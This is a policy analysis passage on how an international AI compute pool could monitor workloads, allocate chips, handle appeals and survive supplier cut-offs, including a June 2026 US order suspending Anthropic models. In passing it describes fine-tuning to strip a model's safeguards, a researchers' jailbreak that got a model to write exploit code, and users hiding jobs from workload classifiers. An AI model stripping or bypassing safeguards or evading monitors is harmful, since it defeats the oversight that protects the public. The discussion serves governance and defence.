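The size of a training run does not show what the model is learning. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, according to Ansari. A user could remove a model's safeguards this way and stay far below any limit meant for frontier training. To catch this, the operator would have to know which model the user started from and test the result.

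The operator's control over inference depends largely on whose model is running. If the pool offers its own model, the operator can scan requests and refuse some. If users bring their own weights, the operator may see only busy chips and encrypted traffic. It could register a digital fingerprint of each approved model to detect any swap, but the fingerprint would not reveal what users ask the model to do.

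Even a request that the operator can read may be ambiguous. A user who asks a model to search a program for flaws may be doing routine maintenance on their own software or preparing to attack somebody else's. AI agents make a user's purpose harder to judge because they work for hours and choose many of their own steps. Scher and Thiergart consider inference difficult to monitor under an international agreement, since inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. A pool's operator at least knows about the copies on its own machines.

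### Oversight against confidentiality

Members will want the operator to stop others from misusing the pool, but they will not run sensitive work where a rival's staff can see it. A company would worry about revealing its training methods, and a defence ministry may not want anyone to know which problem it is working on. If the operator bars its staff from seeing any sensitive work, it can't tell when somebody is using the pool to plan an attack.

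The US national AI research pilot, known as the NAIRR Pilot, has faced a mild form of this problem. Its 2024 instructions told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their proposals because staff from several sites would read them. Researchers can usually explain a project without trade secrets, but a defence ministry would probably leave out the details a reviewer needed to judge whether its work was safe.

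Usage records can also reveal secrets. If a ministry suddenly uses ten times its normal number of chips, a rival with a contact on the operator's staff may guess that something is about to happen.

The pool could give each member its own isolated machines and let that member's government supervise the users. This would protect secrets well, but each government would then decide whether its own defence ministry was following the rules. Alternatively, software could check the work inside hardware that neither the operator nor the user can open, and report only whether the work broke a rule.

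### Checking a workload without seeing it

Most of the second option is still far from ready, according to Ansari's ratings, which range from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms most useful to a pool are listed below.

| Method | What the operator would learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Chips, hours, power and network traffic | Currently deployable |
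| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |
| Attestation by a trusted execution environment | That approved code ran, or that a safety test gave a certain result | Requires research and development |
| Proof of training | That the declared data and steps produced the model | Requires research and development |
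| Secure processor beside each chip | How much computation and which data a job used, and some things it did not do | Requires research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval | That all required parties agreed to a training run before it began | Speculative |

Workload classification infers what a job is doing from signs such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on users who try to hide what they are running. Even at 95 percent, mistakes would be common. Suppose a pool runs 10,000 jobs a week, 100 of them training, and the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of the training jobs and 95 percent of the rest. It would find 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Staff would have to investigate 590 jobs, most of them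 not training, and each investigation could expose confidential information.

Trusted execution environments, the protected parts of a processor that model custody would also rely on, could in principle show that a job avoided a banned dataset or stayed below a computation limit. Ansari says that the version on AI chips does not yet work across several chips, which would rule out any large job. His sources are a few years old, and Nvidia had said that it would add this feature in its next generation, so newer chips may already have it. Protecting the machine from a government that physically possesses it remains a separate problem.

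In proof of training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training for a few of these intervals and checks that the resulting weights match the saved copies. Someone has to see the data and weights to do this, so Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that all parties trust.

They combine this with what they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and the verifier confirms as many as it can, then checks whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a forbidden job. In a 30-day month, 48,000 chips provide about 34.6 million chip-hours. If 2 percent of those hours remain unexplained, and the chips are only as fast as H100s, the unexplained hours are enough for a training run of about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The operator of a large pool would therefore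 have to account for nearly all of its chip-hours. It would at least know how many chips it has, which a verifier working in a rival's country may not.

A pool that opened in the next year or two would have to rely mainly on usage records, identity checks and its staff. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and neither needs new hardware. For sensitive inference, isolated machines are the realistic choice for now, although they leave the operator knowing less than it should.

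### How shared facilities decide today

The most developed example of shared public compute is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. By July 2026 it had deployed 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 "AI factories", which combine AI computing with user support, according to EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

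EuroHPC JU's founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), gives the EU a share of each machine's time equal to its share of the cost, up to 50 percent for the largest machines. The host country or group of countries gets the rest. Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply for the EU's share. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye.

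EuroHPC reviews larger requests more closely. Newcomers who want a small amount of computing time get it in order of arrival, after EuroHPC checks their eligibility and technical fit, which takes at most two working days. Companies that want up to 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 70 chips for a month, get an answer within four working days, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. EuroHPC evaluates larger industrial requests twice a month and can grant access for up to a year. On the scientific track, it sends every proposal to expert reviewers, then awards six months of access in order of arrival.

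Under the 2021 regulation, use must focus on civilian applications. But if the EU asks, the Executive Director must grant direct access for emergencies and for cases the EU considers essential to its security and defence. Commercial users pay market prices and can have no more than 20 percent of the EU's time on a machine. Most users who get free time must share their results openly. EuroHPC can also set time aside for strategic projects. In autumn 2026, according to EuroHPC JU, its Governing Board endorsed time in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, which is building a digital model of the planet.

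EuroHPC's next facilities, called "AI gigafactories", are planned to have more than 100,000 advanced chips each, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory (Council of the European Union, 2025). EuroHPC plans to choose up to seven in early 2027 and open them within 18 months. Industrial consortia will run them, and the EU and member states will get computing time in proportion to what they pay. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires a public body to approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU organisation that might raise security concerns. The host must also report each year on how users used the EU's computing time. These are sensible rules for an international pool to copy, although nobody has yet used them in a dispute.

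The US pilot of the National AI Research Resource is open to US-based researchers and educators, including at universities, non-profits, government agencies and small businesses with federal grants. Proposals go through a monthly review and awards last twelve months, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Staff at participating sites review the proposals, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on a request. MeriTalk reported in September 2026 that the pilot had supported more than 800 projects since January 2024. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) estimates that the pilot's computing power was equal to only about 5,000 H100s. The government is now making the resource permanent, with $35 million over five years for an operations centre led from San Diego (Bruch, 2026).

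The UK's AI Research Resource uses a more unusual method, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Its main call of the summer, described in *AI open access call* (2026), offered 8 million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, equal to running about 910 chips for a year. UK-based researchers and companies could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours for work in priority areas such as fusion energy and medical research. Each applicant reviewed up to five proposals from a group other than their own, so that their scores could not affect their own ranking. Anyone who missed the deadline was disqualified.

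The organisers then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier got time first, and a partial lottery could decide among the good proposals that remained. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, and the business and science department made the final decision and kept the right to pause any project if an urgent national need arose. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the country's computing capacity twenty-fold in five years, according to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025).

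In 2026, UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and a Brazilian physics laboratory offered remote AI computing through a small international scheme for students and early-career researchers from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Ukraine and small island states. The InterAcademy Partnership said that access and training should begin in October. The organisers choose among applicants, and eligibility depends on region and career stage. According to Swissnex's *Compute Grants & Collaboration Projects with the Swiss AI Initiative*, a larger Swiss programme offers millions of GPU-hours and welcomes international collaboration, but applicants must work at academic or public research bodies and commit to open science.

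Users of these programmes are mostly willing to describe their work to strangers and publish the results. People with secret work have good reason not to apply, so the lack of disputes over secret work proves little. EuroHPC's exception for defence is also a poor test, because the EU decides what its own security requires, while two rivals sharing a machine would have no common authority to decide for them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) found that most public computing programmes serve researchers, and it lists military and strategic communications among the reasons for a country to have its own machines. That suggests defence ministries would be reluctant to use an international pool and would be the first to leave it.

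### Three requests in one week

Suppose a pool of 48,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, has 6,000 free when it receives three requests:

- A hospital network in state A wants 1,500 chips to run a model for its staff. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, this is enough for about 14,000 AI agents.
- A defence ministry team in state B wants 2,500 chips for agents that look for software flaws.
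- A company in state C wants 8,000 chips for 90 days to train a new model.

All three states are members, but state C is late with its inventory of data centres. The rules should specify the consequences in advance. It would be reasonable to delay the company's training run until the inventory arrives, but let state C's hospitals and schools keep using the pool, since they depend on it every day.

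At the user level, the hospital is easy to identify. The ministry will not name the members of its team, so the operator could instead accept an official who is responsible for the team's conduct. The company has a large investor from a state outside the pool. Without a rule on foreign ownership, that investor's government might use the company to get access that the pool would refuse to give it directly.

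The hospital's workload is also the easiest to approve. The hospital registers the model's fingerprint and its patients' records stay encrypted, while the operator monitors traffic volume for anything unusual. The company's run would use about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, over twice the level at which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. It would take 17 million GPU-hours, more than double what the UK offered in its whole call. The operator can cap the chip-hours and require tests on the model before the company takes the weights away.

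The ministry's request is the difficult one. Its team says it will search only the ministry's own software for flaws, but showing that software to the operator would reveal the ministry's weaknesses. Much of the software probably also contains open-source code that other countries use, so a flaw the team finds at home may also give it access to systems abroad. No attestation method can show what the ministry will do with the flaw afterwards.

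The pool could exclude military users, as EuroHPC mostly does. This is easy to enforce against a ministry that applies in its own name, but harder against a contractor. Alternatively, the pool could admit the team on isolated machines if it agreed to report any flaw in shared software to the software's maintainers within, say, 90 days, though the operator could not be sure that the team had reported everything. Exclusion seems the better rule for a new pool, because a single attack traced to its machines could drive other members away. But defence ministries will still want computing power, and a pool that excludes them gives them no reason to stop building their own.

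### Dividing what there is

If the pool admits all three, they will want 12,000 chips in total, but only 6,000 are available. The table compares ways to divide those 6,000 chips. It assumes that states A, B and C contribute to the pool in the ratio 1:4:5, and that in an auction the hospital would bid $3 per chip-hour, the company $4 and the ministry $6.

| Rule | Hospital (wants 1,500) | Ministry (wants 2,500) | Company (wants 8,000) |
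|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, passing on what a user does not need | 1,500 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| In proportion to contribution | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| By need, if reviewers believe the ministry's work is urgent | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| By need, if they do not | 1,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Auction | 0 | 2,500 | 3,500 |

Equal shares are easy to explain and require no judgement about anyone's work, but they reward users for splitting up, since two companies would get twice as much as one. Giving equal shares to states instead of users would avoid this, but a country of half a million people would get as much as one of a hundred million.

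Allocation by contribution keeps the largest funders content, which is probably why EuroHPC uses it between the EU and host countries. Here the hospital gets only 40 percent of what it asked for because its country is poor. The rule guarantees less to poorer members, so it gives weak protection to the states least able to buy computing power elsewhere.

Need is the fairest basis in principle but the hardest to apply. The ministry would get 2,500 chips if reviewers believed a claim they cannot check, and none if they did not. Every applicant would learn to call its work urgent. The UK's reviewers at least see the whole proposal, and when they cannot separate the good ones, they use a lottery so that they don't have to invent a difference.

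An auction raises money for new chips and makes users think about what they need, but it can leave a hospital with no computing time. The pool could reduce this risk by giving each member the same number of credits to bid with and letting members sell unused credits. Poorer states would then either get computing time or be paid for giving it up.

The pool would probably work best if it set aside a fixed share for essential services such as hospitals, on criteria agreed in advance, and allocated the rest by credits. If it had reserved 1,500 chips for hospitals, the ministry and the company would be competing for the other 4,500. Reserving capacity has precedents. A US Department of Energy programme gets 10 to 30 percent of the available time on several national machines, and it schedules cuts to users' allocations during the year, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge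 Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). EU law requires the gigafactories to reserve computing resources for EU-funded research.

Live services should also come before training when both have passed the checks, because training can be delayed. With 3,000 chips, the company's 90-day run would take 240 days. The delay would be a serious commercial loss, but the model would still get trained.

### Appeals

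Whoever decides will sometimes be wrong, so refused users need a way to challenge the decision. Under EuroHPC's founding regulation, people can complain to the European Ombudsman about its decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice hears disputes over contracts that give it jurisdiction. This works because the members already accept a common court. An international pool would have to create its own panel or write arbitration into its agreement, and choose panellists from states with no stake in the case.

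Speed would be as important as independence, because a court case can take years and winning is of little use to a user once the chips have gone to somebody else. The operator could let a job continue during an appeal if the dispute is only about priority or payment. If it suspects an attack, it should be able to stop the job at once, as long as a panel reviews the decision within a few days and the user gets the lost time back if the suspicion was unfounded.

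Some appeals will depend on evidence that one side will not show the other. If state B's intelligence service says that the company in state C is training a model for weapons work, it may refuse to reveal how it knows. The panel could examine such evidence in private, but a company that loses on secret evidence will not believe it had a fair hearing. If the panel ignores secret evidence, the operator may sometimes have to keep serving a user it has good reason to fear. A rule that secret evidence can justify a short suspension, but not a permanent exclusion, would limit the damage from wrongly trusting such evidence or wrongly ignoring it.

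## Who could cut off the access that such a body promises?

An international pool with fair rules and a trusted appeals panel could still fail its members, because it would depend on outside suppliers for its models, chips and electricity. Any of those suppliers could stop, and a government could order them to. In June 2026 the US government gave such an order to Anthropic, an American developer of frontier models, and customers around the world lost access to its two newest models the same evening.

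### Nineteen days in June

In early April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The aim was for them to fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would extend the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare or communications. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The European Union got an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation.

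On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

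Later accounts differ on who lost access. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues describe a cut-off of foreign access in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), while Nolan describes a global one in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company disabled both models for every customer. It did so because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

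Some accounts overstate the order's effect on the organisations that joined on 2 June. Anthropic had offered them Mythos Preview, but the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company said its other models were unaffected. A partner that had only the preview presumably kept access to it.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners", all US organisations, and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of customers, whose names it had shared with the government. According to The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, officials approved the customers one by one. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a request, which the company accepted as a short-term step but did not want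 to become the default. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day outage. The government later dropped its restriction on OpenAI too. A customer whose escrow agreement released a spare copy of the weights after 30 days without service would not have received it during that outage.

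### An order with an uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a power to put interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which the department stretched to cover every foreign national.

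The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, even though it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or code. The department could reply that the answers are enough to train an imitation, but according to the essay this argument would probably fail, because the rules do not count a technology as released merely because someone could extract it.

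These arguments did not help anyone in time. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A guarantee that a member can enforce only in court would probably take effect too slowly for a hospital or a power company, even if the member won.

The decision also needed very few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told a congressional committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress asked the department what criteria it would use to restore access, how long this would take and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The IAEA answered such questions for its LEU Bank years before anyone could buy from it.

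### How allies and analysts reacted

Many allied politicians took the order as proof that their countries depended too much on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Politicians from rival parties made the same complaint about dependence, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

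Most of these politicians wanted more national or European AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed something closer to an international pool, in which the EU would share computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

Cybersecurity specialists had a different objection. The order had taken a defensive tool from people protecting the same networks as the Americans. Within a week, more than 100 senior US and allied experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that years of joint operations preserved trust between European and American specialists. But at the start of July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were still frustrated at waiting for Washington to decide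 who could use the models.

Analysts differ on how much the episode will hurt the United States. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might bring leverage in the short term but push allies towards other suppliers later. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no country was close enough to the US in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Both could be right, but if Leicht is, customers cannot count on the fear of losing business to stop Washington from doing it again, at least for now. A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affect its allies.

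Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversals as much as the restriction itself. Governments at the G7 summit in June had discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. That would help the countries on the list but widen the gap with everyone else, and whichever government controlled the list could later remove a country from it.

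### What Pax Silica promises

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU. Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and other technology among partner countries and to counter China's AI development. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) describes the signature as a commitment to work with global partners on AI and supply-chain security.

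Pax Silica now has 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean calls it the best-placed group of its kind, but notes criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

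A non-binding declaration gives its members no legal claim if one of them stops supplying another. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom belonged to Pax Silica in June, yet the Commerce Department's order applied to their citizens as it did to other foreigners. Membership may still be useful, because officials who meet regularly can settle a dispute faster. The German Marshall Fund's paper suggests building on the group to create a transatlantic forum for disputes over AI export controls, since allies have no shared framework for them. Such a forum could warn a pool that a cut-off was coming, but it could not oblige anyone to keep supplying it.

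### Everyone who could stop a pool

Suppose an international body runs a pool of computing power in rented data-centre space and offers its members a model from a commercial developer. At least six parties could interrupt the service, and each would need to make a different promise.

| Party | How it could stop the pool | Promise that would bind it | What the promise would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
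| Model developer | Withdraw the model, or keep newer ones back | Supply contract with a fixed term and a right to new versions | The developer must obey its own government |
| Cloud operator | Suspend the pool's account or switch off its machines | Contract for reserved capacity, with notice before any suspension | The operator must obey its own government, and could go bankrupt |
| Chip maker | Refuse new chips, repairs or software updates | Purchase and support contract | Installed chips keep working but fall behind |
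| Exporting state | Refuse or revoke a licence for chips, weights or remote use | Treaty, or a standing licence that lists the grounds for refusal | The state may invoke national security |
| Host state | Seize the site, bar its staff or order it to close | Host-state agreement that protects the pool's property and staff | The host still has physical control |
| Power supplier | Disconnect the site or ration its electricity | Long-term contract, plus the host state's promise to treat the site as essential | A general shortage; backup generators run only while they have fuel |

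The contracts with companies would be the easiest to sign but the least useful in a political dispute, because such contracts commonly excuse a supplier whose government forbids it to deliver. A pool could win damages from a developer that dropped it for a better-paying customer, but probably not from one in Anthropic's position on 12 June. The promises of the exporting and host states therefore matter most, but they are also the hardest to enforce.

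A second pool may add less security than it seems to if it depends on the same exporting state as the first. Suppose each of the six parties has a 2 percent chance of stopping the first pool each year, independently of the others. That pool then has an 11 percent chance of an interruption in any year. If the members can also use a second pool that depends on six entirely different parties with the same risks, the chance that both pools are interrupted in the same year is about 1.3 percent. If the two pools share one exporting state, the chance is 2.9 percent, and that state accounts for more than two-thirds of it.

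Real risks are not independent, because the same parties have several roles. The Commerce Department acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud. In Belfield's joint project, the United States would be both the host and the main exporting state. Safety measures can also let more governments stop the supply. The shutdown switches in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would do this, although they would protect against an American seizure.

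An order like the one of 12 June could also bar most of an international body's own engineers from working on the model, because the exporting state would regard them as foreign nationals. They could lose access at the same moment as the pool's customers.

Countries could try to protect themselves with leverage instead of promises. Winter-Levy and his colleagues suggest that a middle power find a position in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut the country off. This may work for the Netherlands or Japan, which supply equipment that chipmakers need. It offers little to countries that only buy AI, and they have the most to gain from a pool.

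### How the LEU Bank dealt with its host and its neighbour

Fewer parties could cut off the LEU Bank, because it bought its uranium outright. Once the cylinders had reached Oskemen, the bank did not need further supplies from Orano and Kazatomprom. The remaining danger was that somebody would stop the uranium from leaving.

The IAEA used two agreements to address the risk that a country could cut off access to its fuel bank. Its Board of Governors approved both on the same day, the agency announced. The agreement with Kazakhstan, the host state, governs how the bank operates there, and the agreement with Russia covers transport across Russian territory to and from the bank. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so a cylinder bound for a distant customer has to cross another country.

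The return journey is the important part of the Russian agreement because Russia, a major seller of nuclear fuel, might itself be the supplier that had cut a customer off. The IAEA obtained Russia's consent before the bank held any uranium, when nobody knew who the first customer would be. A government can more easily promise passage to an unknown buyer than to one it is already quarrelling with, so an AI pool should get its promises equally early.

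No customer appears to have tested these agreements yet. They give the IAEA a legal right, but no way to move a train that the host or its neighbour has stopped.

A pool could copy the host-state agreement almost directly. The host would promise not to seize the machines, to admit foreign staff, to keep the electricity on and to leave members' data alone. Transit would be easier than for uranium, because a site with several cables can reroute its traffic if one country blocks it.

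The exporting state is harder to deal with. The LEU Bank needed permission only once to export its uranium from the supplier's country. A pool would need a developer's cooperation for every new model. If remote use counts as an export, it would also need a government's permission for as long as foreigners used the models. Building the pool in a neutral country would not solve this. The American order also required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a foreign country, so US law could still apply to a US model there. The machines would keep running, but the pool's American suppliers could face penalties for helping it.

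### What keeps working after a cut-off

A reactor keeps running on the fuel already loaded when its supplier stops deliveries. Each reload lasts about a year, so a country that loses its supplier just after refuelling has roughly that long to find another or apply to the bank. It has longer if it stores spare fuel.

Users of Fable 5 had no such period. Anthropic's machines calculated the answers they bought on request, so users had nothing to keep using once access ended. The suspension also affected people who had not deliberately chosen the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for the model inside sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, some of which switch to the newest model automatically.

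The damage would have been greater if Anthropic had closed all its models. The older Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so many customers could switch to it, though it was somewhat weaker. Greenberg Traurig noted that some would first have to test the replacement or check it against sector rules. A pool could prepare for this by keeping at least two approved models ready for each essential service, preferably from developers in different countries.

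Weights that a country runs on its own chips are closer to delivered uranium, because they keep working after a cut-off for as long as the chips last. A pool with its own weights and chips falls between that and a developer's remote service. Its members would keep their access if a developer withdrew its service, but that access would still be remote, and the pool's host could cut it off as abruptly as Anthropic did.

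### A promise not to interrupt

Power companies often buy natural uranium and pay an enrichment company to turn it into reactor-grade material. Under the British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance, the government promises not to interrupt these contracts. Unlike the LEU Bank, the assurance includes no uranium reserve. The IAEA lists it among the supply mechanisms established with the agency's approval.

The idea is that in a political dispute the enrichment company usually still wants to sell, but its own government stops it. A promise from that government therefore addresses the cause. The promise costs almost nothing until a dispute arises, but it cannot help if the plant breaks down, and the customer has no backup if the government breaks it.

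The June 2026 interruption fits this pattern well. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers, but its government forbade it. The company said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A stock of chips would not have replaced the lost model, and spare weights would have needed a data centre ready to run them. A binding American promise not to interrupt access would have kept the newest model in service without a reserve of chips or weights.

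For ordinary access to AI, a non-interruption promise is therefore a closer model than the fuel bank. It covers a service that changes every few months, and nobody has to buy or store anything that goes out of date. But the promise would have to come mainly from the United States or China, which together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. A customer that stopped trusting one of them would have few other suppliers.

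The wording would matter a great deal. A useful promise might have four parts:

- The government gives notice before it restricts a service that members already use, except in an emergency.
- An emergency suspension ends after 14 days unless an independent panel extends it.
- Members keep the previous model while the suspension lasts.
- The government restricts its own citizens in the same way.

The American order would have failed most of these tests. It gave no notice, and customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, though they kept older models. The letter singled out foreigners, but for the first two weeks Anthropic's complete shutdown affected everybody equally. The treatment became unequal in practice on 26 June, when only US organisations got Mythos 5 back.

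A government could still break such a promise, and no court could easily force it to resume supply. The government could make its promise more believable by letting an outside custodian hold encrypted weights, to be released if it breaks the promise. A small reserve of computing power could then run the model for essential services. Breaking the promise would no longer cut members off completely, so the government would gain less by doing it.

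### When a supplier has good reason to stop

Reactor fuel is about as dangerous ten years after delivery as on the first day, but a model can turn out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, because people keep finding new ways to use it and get around its safeguards. If the supplier could not withdraw its promise of access, it would have to keep providing that model.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). It expects people eventually to find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole range of harmful abilities. A supply promise lasting several years will therefore probably cover at least one model with a serious weakness that its developer did not know about when it signed.

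The weakness behind the June order was probably not serious. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exploit test on eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and other researchers could check most of the claim. If the claim is right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

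But officials had to decide before they could know this. If the bypass had opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities, a rule requiring a month's notice would have given attackers a month to use them. Even Anthropic, which lost more from the order than any other company, wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it uses a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

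Remote access gives customers a less secure hold on a model, but it makes flaws in the model easier to fix. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. Because everyone used the model on machines that Anthropic controlled or supplied, the fix reached every user when service resumed. Anthropic could not have applied it to weights that a foreign government was running by itself.

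A supply agreement could allow suspension for narrowly defined safety reasons. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The agreement could allow immediate suspension above a certain score and only a repair below it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored close to zero for added ability. The developer and its government both have a stake in the score, so the pool's own technical staff or an outside panel should check it within days.

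A rule of equal treatment would be a useful second check, since a model too dangerous for a Canadian hospital is probably too dangerous for an American one. The rule cannot be absolute, because some dangers depend on the user. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the US government feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic could not separate those users from everyone else at a few hours' notice. A pool that had already checked its users could cut off the few who raised that concern and keep serving the rest, giving the exporting state less reason to stop the whole supply.

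## Would guaranteed access persuade states not to build their own frontier AI?

A state that can count on getting frontier AI from elsewhere has less reason to build its own. If many states reasoned this way, fewer frontier projects would compete, and those that remained might face less pressure to cut corners on safety. This argument works only if states prefer reliable access to ownership and the countries that lead in AI prefer sharing it to keeping it for themselves.

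### Who makes the argument, and what they would share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests that leading states could promise to share some of their profits and useful technology. A state that believed the promise might gain more by cutting its own AI spending than by entering a risky race in which the winner takes nearly everything.

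GovAI's study lists three things that countries could share: resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and money. Most of this sharing needs no custodian. A government can subsidise cloud computing for foreign researchers, a company can charge less in poorer countries, and a treasury can send cash. The main exception, which the study compares to CERN, is a pool of computing power that several states or an international organisation would set up.

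In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) also proposes a system without a custodian. The United States, its democratic allies and most other willing states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinating export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the first two commitments. A central organisation would write standards and check compliance. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved inference capacity, training for local experts, and cash.

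Members of Chips for Peace could still build frontier AI if they regulated it. The shared benefits would therefore do more to persuade states to accept rules than to stop building, while the export controls would stop outsiders from building by denying them chips. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it received. This is a good reason to share access instead of the chips and weights themselves, but recipients would find access less reassuring because the supplier could withdraw it.

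Ho and colleagues would likewise use membership of their Frontier AI Collaborative to reward states that accept stricter rules. MacAskill's plan for Forethought most clearly trades access for restraint. It does involve custody, and it reserves its benefits for outsiders that stop training frontier models.

Dissuasion therefore does not strictly require custody. A custodian could help mainly by making access more reliable.

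### How reliable access would have to be

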